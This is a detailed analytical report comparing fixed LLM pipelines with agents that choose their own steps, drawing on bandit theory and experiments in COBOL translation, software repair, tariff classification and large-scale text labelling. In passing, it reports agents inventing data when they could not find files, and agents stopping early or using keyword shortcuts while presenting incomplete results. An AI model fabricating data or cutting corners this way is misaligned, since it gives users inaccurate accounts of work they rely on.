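| 2 | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | *T*^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | *T*^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | *T*^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| Results after every trial | *T*^(1/2) | 1,000 |

In general, about log log *T* batches are enough for the worst case. A stricter measure, which accounts for how far the best option is ahead of the others, requires about log *T*. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that about log *T* batches match the best fully sequential result up to a constant factor. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021) obtained similar results with a different algorithm in *Batched Thompson Sampling*. So a company could submit the million letters in a handful of batches and lose little by not reacting to each letter.

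Gao and colleagues used a fixed script. It tries all remaining options equally often in each batch, then drops any whose average is too far behind the leader's. In the last batch, it uses only the best remaining option. They also showed that choosing the batch sizes during the run is essentially no better than setting them beforehand.

The theorems apply to a fixed set of options. Each option's results must be independent, measurable as a single number, and have an average that does not change. Choosing among five prompts may meet these conditions, but research and software design usually do not. In that work, the best option may be one nobody has thought of when the run starts, and an early choice can change the value of later ones.

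### Steps that have to wait

If a step needs the result of an earlier one, the two cannot run at the same time, whether a script or a model chooses them. A job whose longest chain has *d* such steps, each taking *t* minutes, takes at least *d* × *t* minutes, however many machines are available. The ten-test search takes five hours even with a thousand machines.

The only way to avoid this is to do work before knowing whether it will be needed. The company can test version 512 together with versions 256 and 768, one of which it would have to test next. This is the five-round search in the table, which takes half as long and uses 15 tests instead of 10. Covering *s* steps in a round requires 2^*s* − 1 tests, so the one-round search, which covers all ten steps, requires 1,023.

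When each step depends on the one before it, this limits how fast a job can finish but not how many jobs can run in parallel. A thousand independent searches or agents can run at once, even though each must take its own steps in order.

An agent can shorten a chain of steps if it finds a more direct route to the answer. But it also adds time to each step, because the model must read each result before the next step starts, while code can choose a branch almost instantly. In a hypothetical job with 20 steps of 5 seconds each, a model that takes 10 seconds to choose each step would increase the total time from 100 seconds to 300.

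### When nobody can write the branches

A developer can sometimes write the control flow even when the number of possible paths is huge. Dean and colleagues describe a knapsack problem with two types of item, in which the best policy is to use type A if the remaining capacity is odd and type B if it is even, as long as both types remain. A decision tree for this policy with 40 items would have at least 137 billion end points, but the policy can be written in one line of code.

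The developer needs a rule that covers the cases, and there are two reasons it may be hard to write one. First, code may be unable to interpret a result, such as an error message in unfamiliar wording. A router can often solve this by having a model sort the message into one of several known categories. Second, the right response may be missing from the list of planned responses because nobody knew what the job would require. In that case, a model can compose a new step, which written branches cannot do.

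The missing library in the version search could present either difficulty. If the possible remedies are to install the library, use a substitute or skip the version, a router is enough. If the remedy is to rewrite part of the program to work without the library, someone or something must invent the steps. Even then, if the steps can be foreseen once the particular job is known, a model can write a script before the run starts.

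The bounds above do not show how common this kind of work is. They also assume a fixed set of available steps, so they cannot measure the value of inventing a new one.

### Two opposing forecasts

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete "tool AIs", which only supply information while people approve and carry out every action. His first reason is economic. If a person overseeing a trading algorithm accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of decisions. The better the algorithm gets, the more there is to gain from removing the person.

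This is an argument against requiring human approval, and it favours an unattended pipeline as much as an agent. The confusion comes from the definition of a tool, which Gwern quotes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but the tool displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries out the action. By this definition, a program that files letters overnight is an agent even if a developer set every step in advance.

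Gwern's second reason is that systems which can choose actions also learn and reason better. He notes that a sequential trial, which may stop early, often needs only a fraction of the sample of a fixed trial. On a simple problem, a classifier that can request the most informative examples may reach an error rate of *ε* with a number of examples proportional to log(1/*ε*) instead of 1/*ε*. But statisticians write the stopping rule before a sequential trial begins, and the classifier can choose its examples by a formula, so these cases support adaptivity that scripts can provide. Other cases concern training, such as AlphaGo, a Go program that improved by playing against itself. A developer can still use a model trained this way in a single step of a fixed pipeline.

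Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool. An agent can match a tool by choosing not to act, and it does better when acting helps. He adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain. For the same reason, ADAPT can never be smaller than NONADAPT. The proof is valid for the best possible agent, but real models make mistakes. If a job has a known sequence of 50 steps and a model has a 2% chance of departing from it at each step, the model follows the whole sequence in only 36% of runs.

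His remaining argument is more relevant to the problem of unwritten branches. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so a collection of random robot-arm movements might not include a successful grip. The robot has to try its best candidate, learn from the result and try again. A script can also run this cycle if a validator can score each attempt. If only complete success can be measured, the script has no partial scores to guide it, and a model's judgement about what to try next becomes more valuable.

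In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to consist mainly of services. Each service performs a bounded task, and developers combine them into larger systems, much as a self-driving car combines vision with planning. One of the services is developing new services, so general capability can grow without a general agent, and developers can test the components separately. Drexler concludes that agents with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad, self-modifying systems with their own goals, "offer no compelling value". He also holds that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop without slowing it down.

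The two forecasts conflict less than their titles suggest. Drexler rejects the self-modifying AGI agent but explicitly includes bounded agents among the useful services. An agent that chooses which customer records to search is compatible with his view. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

Drexler and Gwern do differ on what should happen when no existing procedure covers a task. In Drexler's model, a development service builds and tests a new component, which then handles all similar tasks. In Gwern's, an agent works out what to do and learns as it goes. Which is cheaper depends largely on how often the situation recurs. If a new procedure costs *B* to build and *c* per use, and an agent costs *a* per use, the procedure is cheaper after *B*/(*a* − *c*) uses. With invented costs of $500 to build the procedure, 10 cents per use and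 35 cents per use for the agent, the procedure is cheaper after 2,000 uses. A procedure is therefore more likely to be worth building for a new type of complaint that arrives every day than for a fault that occurs once.

A defender of agents can reply that something must still choose which services to call. Drexler assigns this to a further service that coordinates the others. If a model runs that service and chooses the sequence during the run, an agent controls the system, even if each component is a fixed pipeline. If written rules set the sequence, the system will fail on tasks that the rules do not cover. Neither work contains a measured comparison of agents and pipelines on the same tasks. Drexler also wrote before developers had built agents on large language models.

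### Whether an agent is itself a fixed loop

The loop that calls an agent's model and runs its tools is ordinary code that a developer writes before the run, and the model's parameters normally don't change during the run. One could therefore object that an agent is also a fixed pipeline, with one repeating step.

The mathematics partly supports the objection. Dean and colleagues define an adaptive policy as a function that takes the remaining items and capacity and returns the next item. The same function is applied repeatedly until the knapsack overflows. Every adaptive strategy is a fixed rule in this sense, whether it is one line of code or billions of model parameters. Drexler likewise writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents".

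The remaining difference is one of degree, in where the rule is stored and how much it can select. A router that assigns one of ten labels can send a letter down ten paths, all of which a developer can test. An agent with ten tools and 20 steps can follow 10²⁰ sequences of tools, before counting the requests it can write for each tool. The knapsack with odd and even capacities shows that the number of paths is not decisive, but a developer can read the rule for that knapsack and prove things about it. Nobody can do the same with a large model's parameters, so the developer has to rely on trials and on limits that the surrounding code enforces, such as a maximum number of steps.

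Control is a matter of degree, so an experimenter can move one decision at a time from code to the model while keeping the model, tools and validators the same. In the version search, letting the model choose which version to test next would either leave the guaranteed maximum at ten tests or raise it, but letting it decide how to respond to an unforeseen failure could allow a stalled search to finish.

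## Experiments that vary only who controls the sequence of steps

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) comes closest to changing only who controls the steps. Most other studies compare whole systems, or also change the instructions or the number of model calls.

### Translating COBOL with and without a model in control

Many banks and governments still rely on COBOL, an old programming language that few programmers know well. Lwin and Kumar had language models translate COBOL programs into Python using two versions of a system called ATLAS. Both versions used the same prompts, settings, source programs and three models. They also had the same six tools, which were for reading, writing and listing files, fetching web pages, running commands and version control.

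In the fixed pipeline, code applies the model's edits, validates the result and runs the tests, always in that order. It branches only on conditions it can check itself, such as whether a file has changed, and limits the number of retries. In the agent, the model makes these decisions, including how to repair a failure.

The programs came from a public test suite of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It contains 382 COBOL programs, and those in the evaluation average about 1,200 lines. Lwin and Kumar ran each program several times and reported four measures:

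- **Computational accuracy** is the share of a program's tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original.
- **Success rate** is the share of runs in which the translation runs without errors and passes every test.
- **5th percentile** is the accuracy below which the worst 5% of a program's runs fall.
- **Worst-tenth average** is the mean accuracy of the worst 10% of a program's runs.

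| Model | Who controls the steps | Computational accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
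| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

The pipeline is slightly ahead on accuracy and the agent on success rate. Both can be true because a successful run has an accuracy of 1, so the failed runs account for the whole shortfall. If *CA* is the computational accuracy and *SR* the success rate, the average accuracy of the failed runs is:

(*CA* − *SR*)/(1 − *SR*)

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gives 65% for the pipeline and 56% for the agent. The figures are 66% and 43% with the GPT model, and 70% and 55% with Grok. The agent fails less often, but its failures are worse. For throughput, the success rate matters more, because a translation that passes only two thirds of its tests is not yet acceptable. A programmer who has to repair the failed translations may still prefer the pipeline's.

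Lwin and Kumar conclude that fixed control improves the worst runs and makes results less variable. The pipeline's worst runs score higher than the agent's, but so does its average run. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the worst-tenth average is 0.013 below the overall average in both versions. With Claude, the gap is 0.013 for the pipeline and 0.015 for the agent. The versions differ clearly only with Grok (0.018 and 0.024). The small gaps also suggest that a given program scores about the same in every run. If so, most failures occur on the same few programs, and running the pipeline again would fix few of them.

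### How far to trust the differences

Lwin and Kumar report no significance tests or confidence intervals, and they do not state how many times they ran each program. As a rough check, if we treat the 382 programs as independent trials with one run each, the standard error of the difference in success rate is about two percentage points. The observed differences are 1.6, 2.7 and 3.4 points, so none reaches two standard errors. A proper analysis would compare the two versions program by program and might detect a real advantage for the agent. The differences in accuracy are smaller, at 0.2 to 0.5 points.

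A separate tally of test cases also raises doubts. In the suite's largest module, the COBOL originals contain 4,369 cases, yet the pipeline's translations pass 4,390. A faithful translation should not pass more cases than the original contains. The totals for the translations also don't match the sums of their rows, which are 9,084 passes for the pipeline and 9,029 for the agent, a difference of 0.6%. It is safest to conclude that the two versions translate about equally well.

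The difference in cost is much larger. On complex modules, the agent often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while the pipeline used roughly 400,000 to 700,000. Lwin and Kumar put the greatest saving at a factor of 3.5, and for the most expensive module they estimate over $140 per successful translation with the agent and about $40 with the pipeline. These amounts look high for the token counts. At $140, 2.25 million tokens would be $62 per million, whereas all 6.2 million tokens in the customer letters example would cost $35 at Anthropic's full price for Opus 5. The ratio between the agent's cost and the pipeline's is therefore more useful than the dollar figures.

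A company that can't afford to translate all its programs could produce up to 3.5 times as many working translations with the pipeline as with the agent. If a company instead has a short list of programs that must all work, it would have to compare the cost of the agent's extra tokens with the cost of a programmer's time. For example, if the agent uses an extra 1.4 million tokens on each of 100 programs and gets two or three more of them right, it uses about 50 to 70 million extra tokens for each additional working program.

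Human approval does not explain the results. ATLAS lets a user influence whether a run proceeds or stops, but Lwin and Kumar describe no approval step in the experiment, and automatic tests scored both versions. Lwin, the first author, is affiliated with Astrio, a San Francisco company, as well as with Bucknell University, and the code is on Astrio's GitHub account. ATLAS is built around fixed control, so the conclusion favours the design of a system to which Lwin has a business tie. The code is public, so others can repeat the experiment.

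The design could also have biased the comparison in both directions. The pipeline's code already contains a sensible order of stages, which the agent has to work out. Giving both versions the same prompts keeps the wording constant, but a prompt that suits a translation step may lack instructions for planning the whole job. However, the agent could keep trying for longer than the pipeline, whose retries were limited, so some of the agent's higher success rate may come from extra attempts rather than better choices. Giving the pipeline the agent's token budget would help to separate these effects.

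### From Agentless to later repair systems

Researchers have compared pipelines and agents more often on software repair. A common benchmark is SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs in Python projects. Each system receives the project's code and a description of the bug, and succeeds if its changes to the code pass the benchmark's tests.

Most early systems for this test were agents. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTLESS*, built a pipeline with three fixed stages instead:

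1. **Find the place to edit.** The model sees a tree of the project's files and names the suspicious ones, and a similarity search adds others. The model then narrows the choice to classes and functions, and finally to particular places in the code.
2. **Write patches.** The model writes several alternative patches for those places.
3. **Test and choose.** The model writes tests that reproduce the bug. Code runs these together with the project's existing tests, ranks the patches and submits the best one.

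Agentless fixed 96 bugs (32%) at an average cost of $0.70 per bug, the best result among open-source systems at the time. Xia and colleagues argued that letting agents choose their own steps hurt their performance, because an agent could take 30 or 40 turns on a bug, misread the feedback from its tools and let an early mistake affect every later decision.

The result showed that a pipeline could compete with agents on work that seemed to require them. But the rival systems also had different prompts, tools and sometimes models, so the comparison could not establish that fixed control was the reason. Xia and colleagues also found that the benchmark's problem descriptions contained the exact solution in 4.3% of cases, lacked essential information in 10%, and suggested a misleading fix in 5%.

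Later results allow comparisons on the same model. *SGAGENT* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of three agents and lists its results beside those of earlier systems. The last column below shows the total cost divided by the number of bugs fixed.

| Model | System | Design | Bugs fixed out of 300 | Cost per bug attempted | Cost per bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless 1.5 | Pipeline | 123 (41.0%) | $1.30 | $3.17 |
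| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | KGCompass | Pipeline | 137 (45.7%) | $0.20 | $0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands | Agent | 125 (41.7%) | $1.30 | $3.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SGAgent | Three agents in a fixed order | 154 (51.3%) | $1.48 | $2.88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | KGCompass | Pipeline | 175 (58.3%) | $0.20 | $0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent | Agent | 170 (56.7%) | about $1.60 | about $2.82 |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless and OpenHands cost the same, and the number of bugs they fixed differed by only two. But KGCompass, a pipeline that uses a map of how parts of the code relate, fixed 14 more bugs than Agentless on the same model. On Claude 4 Sonnet, KGCompass matched SWE-agent at about an eighth of the cost. Changing the model made more difference than any change of system in the table, since KGCompass fixed 38 more bugs with Claude 4 Sonnet than with its predecessor. All these models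 are now well behind the newest ones, which may handle long sequences of choices better.

SGAgent has the best score on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it combines both kinds of control. Its first agent looks for the fault, its second studies the surrounding code and suggests a repair, and its third writes the patches. The developers fixed that order, but the first two agents choose which parts of the project to search. A script modelled on Agentless then tests and ranks the patches. Each bug costs $1.48, of which $0.35 goes to the first agent, $0.59 to the second and $0.54 to the third.

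Zhang and colleagues attribute a 13.3% increase in repairs to the added suggestion stage, which a developer could also add to a pipeline. With Claude 4, SGAgent fixed 60.7% of the bugs, only about seven bugs more than KGCompass. The paper also reports that SGAgent fixed 43 bugs that Agentless missed, while Agentless fixed 32 that SGAgent missed. The systems' totals should therefore differ by 11, but they differ by 31, so at least one set of figures is wrong.

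### Making only the file search agentic

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) changed a smaller part of the process in *BLAGENT*. Their system, BLAgent, only finds the files that need editing, so it can replace the file search in Agentless while the later stages remain a pipeline.

A program first splits the project's code at natural boundaries, such as the ends of functions, and labels each piece with its file path. A model rewrites the bug report as two search queries, one about the parts of the code involved and one about the faulty behaviour. A similarity search with these queries collects about 15 candidate files. An agent, which cannot search outside these candidates, then inspects outlines of the files and scores them. A final model call reads the relevant passages of the best files and reorders them.

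On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, BLAgent ranked a correct file first for 78.6% of the bugs, compared with 62.3% for Agentless's file search. Al Mamun and Uddin also tested a fixed procedure that searched the same labelled pieces of code and ranked the files with a single model call. It scored 67.3%. The better pipeline therefore accounts for about 5 of the 16 percentage points that BLAgent gained over Agentless, and the rewritten queries and the agent's inspection together account for the other 11.

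When BLAgent supplied the files, Agentless repaired over 20% more bugs, and up to 25% more. This is good evidence that an agent can help within one stage, but it doesn't isolate the agent's contribution, because the search around it improved at the same time.

Al Mamun and Uddin also compared BLAgent with LocAgent, which can follow links through the whole project. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. LocAgent exhausted its $300 budget after 182 bugs and ranked a correct file first for 82.4% of them. BLAgent did so for 90.6% of the same bugs at about one eighteenth of the cost. The two systems differ in more than the agent's freedom, but LocAgent's wider search was not worth its cost here.

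A tight limit can also exclude the right file. For 14 of the 300 bugs, BLAgent's candidates included no correct file, so the agent could not succeed. In five of these cases, the search found the code where the symptom appeared, but the fault was in another file that this code depended on. An agent free to follow such dependencies could have found it. A developer could instead write a rule that adds these dependencies to the candidates, but the agent would then have more to read. When Al Mamun and Uddin extended each search to 50 results, the average number of candidates rose from 15 to about 63.

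### The effect of extra calls and better prompts

Some studies measure the value of using more model calls while developers keep control of the sequence of steps. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) tests three such procedures. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answer. Best-of-N produces three answers and selects one. In Debate, two copies of a model each write an answer, read the other's and revise their own, and a judge then combines the results.

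The tests covered five open models and 200 problems each from programming, chess and mathematics. Self-Refine had the largest average gain over a single call that told the model to reason step by step, at 4.6 percentage points on programming (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 7.1), but it used about twice as many tokens. None of the procedures reliably beat the single call in chess.

This study does not isolate control flow, because none of its systems is an agent that uses tools. A model affects the sequence of steps only in Self-Refine, which can stop early if the criticism finds nothing to improve. But three of the study's results help in judging experiments that do compare agents with pipelines.

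Prompts can matter far more than the order of steps. Leins and colleagues used software to improve the prompts, with the same maximum budget for every procedure. On 50 programming problems, the software raised the single-call prompt's accuracy from 20% to 82%, partly by specifying the required input and output. In the COBOL experiment, a prompt that happened to suit one version better could therefore have produced a larger difference than any in the results.

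The choice of model can reverse a result. On programming, Best-of-N scored 18 points above the single call with one model and 4 points below it with another. The fixed procedures also did not help systematically more on harder problems. This may not hold for agents, but it is a reason not to assume that every hard task needs a more elaborate system.

Extra structure can sometimes improve results. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) tests three ways of turning factory scheduling problems into code that standard software can solve. A direct request to a model gave fully correct results in 14.8% of runs, a single agent in 33.3% and a workflow with several agents in 59.3%. The single agent and the workflow each described the problem correctly in about 78% of runs, so the difference between them came entirely from turning that description into working code.

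The larger workflow used 66% more tokens than the single agent and produced 78% more correct results, so it used slightly fewer tokens per correct result. The number of agents also changed, so the gain cannot be attributed to the change in who controlled the steps. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares a single agent with fixed multi-agent workflows on ten sets of tasks, using the same models, tools and scoring rules. It also changes the number of agents, and it warns that a workflow can do better on one benchmark but worse across a wider range of tasks.

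### Instructions that already contain the plan

A developer can pass knowledge of a job to an agent through its instructions. In the master's dissertation *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) tested how much this helps. The OpenHands agent, running on GPT-4o, attempted 12 office tasks in a simulated financial firm, such as calculating capital gains or checking the beneficiaries of a trust. Each task came with either a brief description or detailed instructions that specified the data sources, the method and the form of the output.

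| | Brief instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 (49%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Average number of steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost | $0.137 | $0.124 |

Milsom calls the brief version "high autonomy" and the detailed version "low autonomy", but the model chose its own actions in both. The experiment therefore measures the value of better instructions, not of a fixed sequence of steps. With only 12 tasks and one model, it is too small to give a precise figure.

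With brief instructions, the agent often failed to find or open the right files, and sometimes made up data to replace them. On analysis and calculation tasks, detailed instructions raised the average share of checkpoints passed from about 57% to 82%. On tasks that required messages, calendars or coordination between systems, the share stayed at about 36%, because knowing the plan did not help the agent log in or deliver its work.

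A pipeline's code contains its developer's knowledge of how to do the task. If an experimenter compares the pipeline with an agent that has only a short description of the goal, part of any advantage the pipeline shows comes from that knowledge and not from fixed control. A fair test would give the agent a written account of the pipeline's stages and let it depart from them.

### A pipeline for customs codes

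Customs officers classify traded goods under a long hierarchy of codes, with notes that determine which code takes priority. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) automated this work. Despite the word "agentic" in the title, the system is a fixed six-stage pipeline. It extracts the product's attributes, retrieves about 40 possible headings, cuts them to ten, reads the relevant legal notes to reduce these to three, chooses a subheading, and gives a final ranking with quotations from the rules.

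On 632 products from the *HSCodeComp* (2025) benchmark, the first choice of Zhang and colleagues' pipeline matched the published label 75.0% of the time at the four-digit level and 64.2% at the six-digit level. *HSCodeComp* tests several agent systems on GPT-5, and the best reached 46.8%, but it predicted ten-digit codes and the pipeline used a different model. Zhang and colleagues did not run an agent themselves, so neither paper shows whether fixed control helps with this task.

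The error analysis suggests how much an agent could add. Of 158 wrong four-digit codes, 35 arose because the first search missed the correct heading. An agent could detect a poor list of results and search again. In 102 other cases, however, the pipeline kept the correct heading through to the detailed comparison and then ranked another one above it. A different order of steps would not necessarily correct these ranking errors.

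Some of the apparent errors may also be errors in the labels. Another model and then a human expert reviewed 226 disagreements at the six-digit level. They judged that the rules better supported the pipeline in 96 cases and the published label in 34. Another 83 were open to professional disagreement, and 13 had faulty data. Counting the 96 and the 13 as correct would raise the pipeline's accuracy to 81.5%. Zhang and colleagues give 85.8%, which does not follow from their counts. The reviewers checked only the disagreements, so they could have found wrong labels that counted against the pipeline but not wrong labels that the pipeline had matched.

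### Which jobs favour code and which favour a model

The evidence for fixed control is strongest for work like the COBOL translation, where the stages are known beforehand and automatic tests can check the result. Letting a model choose the order of the stages brings little benefit there, and its deliberation uses tokens on every program. Lwin and Kumar expect the pipeline's advantage to shrink where validators are weak or missing, but they did not test this.

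Letting a model choose the steps is more useful when each item needs information from a different place. Bug reports often describe a symptom far from its cause, and BLAgent outperformed a single ranking call by inspecting candidate files before ranking them. Its developers still confined the agent to one stage and a short list of candidates. For similar work, such as finding the right records for each customer complaint, a pipeline with an agent in one stage would be a sensible first design to test.

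Lwin and Kumar also suggest that agents may do better on exploratory work, such as restructuring software without a detailed specification. None of these experiments can settle that claim, and it is hard to test because researchers need tasks for which they can both write a pipeline and score the results reliably. These requirements exclude much of the work whose branches nobody can write in advance, so averages over such experiments are likely to understate what agents add across all kinds of work. The experiments also score one program, bug or product at a time, so they do not test whether an agent would cover every item on a long list.

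These experiments also cannot measure the value of removing human approval. Neither version of the COBOL system had a human approval step, and neither did the repair systems or the wealth-management agent. Such experiments therefore estimate only the part of the gain that comes from the agent. Lwin and Kumar also measured tokens rather than elapsed time, so their results cannot show how much a reviewer would slow either version. Measuring that would require running the same system with and without the reviewer and timing both.

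## Experiments that apply one operation to many items

The 10,000 letters can be labelled in parallel because no label depends on any other. For the same reason, a wrong label affects only its own letter. If a model mislabels 1% of the letters, 100 go to the wrong department and the other 9,900 are unaffected.

It is harder to be sure that every letter gets a label. Code that goes through all 10,000 letters in order leaves none out, but a model that chooses which letters to open might read 50, search the rest for the word "refund" and stop. Researchers can detect such omissions by giving a system a whole collection of texts.

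### Filters and summaries in plain language

An ordinary database query relies on columns such as the date, so it can't select all letters from angry customers when no column records anger. Semantic operators make this possible by having a model apply a condition or instruction, which the user states in plain language, to the records. A semantic filter keeps the records that meet a condition, a map writes something new for each record, a join matches records from two tables by meaning, and an aggregation condenses many records into one result, such as a summary. When a developer chooses the operators and their order in advance, the result is a fixed pipeline.

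In *Deep Research is the New Analytics System*, Russo and Kraska (2025) compared such pipelines with agents on two questions, running each system three times.

For the first question, the systems had to search 132 files of statistics on fraud and identity theft to find the ratio between the numbers of identity theft reports in 2024 and 2001. Both numbers were in a single file. Russo and Kraska's handwritten pipeline filtered for relevant files and then calculated the ratio. It read all 132 files even after finding the answer, because a filter has no rule for stopping. It also judged each file separately, although several contained 2024 figures and choosing the right one required comparing them. The agent opened only the files whose names seemed promising. This was far cheaper, but the agent often used the wrong file.

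The second question was which of 250 emails from the energy company Enron contained firsthand discussion of certain business deals. Here the agent needed to read every email, but it searched for keywords, read a few of the matches and returned those. It found fewer than half of the relevant emails. Russo and Kraska observed that agents plan well but execute their plans poorly. For example, an agent may plan to read files until it finds a figure, then give up after the fourth or fifth file.

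In their combined design, an agent explores the data, decides what to ask, and writes a program of semantic operators. Ordinary software then optimises that program and applies it to the records.

| Question | System | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft ratio | Handwritten pipeline | 17.0% average error | $1.66 | 215 s |
| | Agent | 27.6% average error | $0.03 | 77 s |
| | Combined design | 0.02% average error | $1.17 | 583 s |
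| Enron emails | Agent | 46% of relevant emails found | $0.08 | 37 s |
| | Agent with semantic operators as tools | 97% found | $3.76 | 2,000 s |
| | Combined design | 97% found | $0.87 | 546 s |

On the emails, the combined design's F1 score, which also penalises irrelevant results, was 1.95 times that of the plain agent. An agent that could call semantic operators one at a time found just as many emails, but it often ran filters on emails that an earlier filter had already rejected. The combined design avoided this waste and used cheaper models for some operators, which cut the cost by 77%.

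The results are less favourable to agents than they look. On the first question, the pipeline calculated the right ratio in all three runs, but in two of them an irrelevant file also passed the filter and produced a second ratio, and the scoring averaged the errors of both ratios. A final call comparing the candidate files might have removed much of this error without an agent. On the emails, Russo and Kraska write that a handwritten pipeline answers almost perfectly, but they did not include one in their measured comparison. The email results therefore show that the agent needed semantic operators, but not whether the operators would have worked as well without an agent.

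### A larger test with five systems

In *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 40 requests about spreadsheets, most of which had 200 rows. In their system, TADA-Agent, Claude Opus 5 writes a Python program for each request. The program can call two operations that run on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Tagging returns one piece of text per row, as a semantic map does, and Categorization returns a list of categories for the whole collection. Code does the sorting, counting and statistics.

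Suppose an analyst wants to sort complaints by the customer's frustration and see whether frustration predicts how long a complaint takes to resolve. The program has the model score each complaint once, and code then uses the stored scores for both tasks. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that any system with a semantic map can do the same. They compared five arms:

- TADA-Agent, with both operations.
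- Semantic operators from an existing system called LOTUS, running on the same small model.
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had neither operation and chose its own method.
- A code-only system, which had to express every judgement about the text in ordinary code.
- A single prompt, with no further steps.

In the first three rows of the table, the score is the share of evaluated units, usually rows, that a judge model rated at least as good as a reference. The other rows count complete outputs that met the same standard.

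| Type of task | TADA-Agent | Semantic operators | Claude Code | Code only | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 98.6% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| Extracting fields | 98.9% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 90.6% | 82.5% |
| Generating text or ratings within set limits | 89.1% | 78.6% | 84.2% | 35.0% | 60.3% |
| Grouping | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Filtering | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
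| Summarising | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Numerical and time analysis | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Finding anomalies | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

On ranking tasks, TADA-Agent's order correlated best with the reference order (0.80, against 0.77 for Claude Code and 0.75 for semantic operators), but semantic operators came closer to the reference scores.

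The reference came from a separate TADA run, which may favour TADA-Agent. On the seven requests with known answers, which avoid this problem, TADA-Agent scored 100%, and semantic operators scored 100% on five and at least 98% on the other two. The counts of complete outputs are also small, since each comes from two to four requests run three times. The 95% interval is 57% to 98% for a count of 8 of 9, and 27% to 81% for 5 of 9. The arms also differed in their prompts and batching, so TADA-Agent's lead in the table can't be attributed to any one feature.

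On tasks that required an answer for each row, the single prompt lost between 461 and 643 rows per run. TADA-Agent and the code-only system lost none, because code ensured that each row had an answer. TADA-Agent's answers were better than the code-only system's because it also used a model.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an older model, a whole table and asked the model to return it sorted. It returned 79 of 100 rows, and only 400 of 1,000. When the model scored the rows and code sorted them, the output was complete at every size. They tested each size only once, on artificial text.

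### Thirty thousand reviews

The same researchers also ran tests on larger collections, with categories fixed in advance. TADA-Agent's software split the rows into batches of up to 1,000, sent each batch to the model with the same instruction and put the answers back in order. Planning mattered little here, so the test was close to a comparison between a fixed loop and an agent. The reference answers came from three rounds of labelling by strong models.

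| Task | TADA-Agent | Claude Code | LOTUS, on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 32,179 app reviews | 97.3% | 81.7% | 95.4% |
| Topic of the same reviews | 94.2% | 85.6% | 88.1% |
| Category of 6,628 messages | 83.7% | 65.8% | 70.6% |

Claude Code was also less consistent. Its accuracy on topics ranged from 72% to 93%, and an earlier run reached a three-hour limit without producing anything. It logged at most 65,000 output tokens for a sentiment run, or about two per review, which suggests that it labelled most reviews with rules in code instead of having a model read each one. If so, it took a shortcut similar to the keyword search in the Enron emails, although it still labelled every review.

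Xie and colleagues estimate that LOTUS, which makes a separate call for each row, would need 36 to 42 hours to process all 32,179 reviews one at a time. TADA-Agent took 12 to 37 minutes in runs without provider failures. At 4.7 seconds per row, LOTUS would finish in about 25 minutes with 100 simultaneous calls if the provider could handle them. Parallel calls would not reduce its token use, which Xie and colleagues put at three to five times TADA-Agent's. A developer can choose larger batches in a fixed pipeline too.

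Batching is more difficult when nobody knows the categories beforehand. If each batch reports only its own five most common complaints, a complaint that ranks fifth overall may fall to sixth in some batches and lose part of its count. Xie and colleagues therefore have each batch report *r* categories, where *r* is at least the number *k* that the user wants. With *B* batches of at least *n* texts and *C* categories in all, they prove that

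P(correct top *k*) ≥ 1 − *B*(*C* − *r*) × Σ exp(−*n*Δᵢ²/2)

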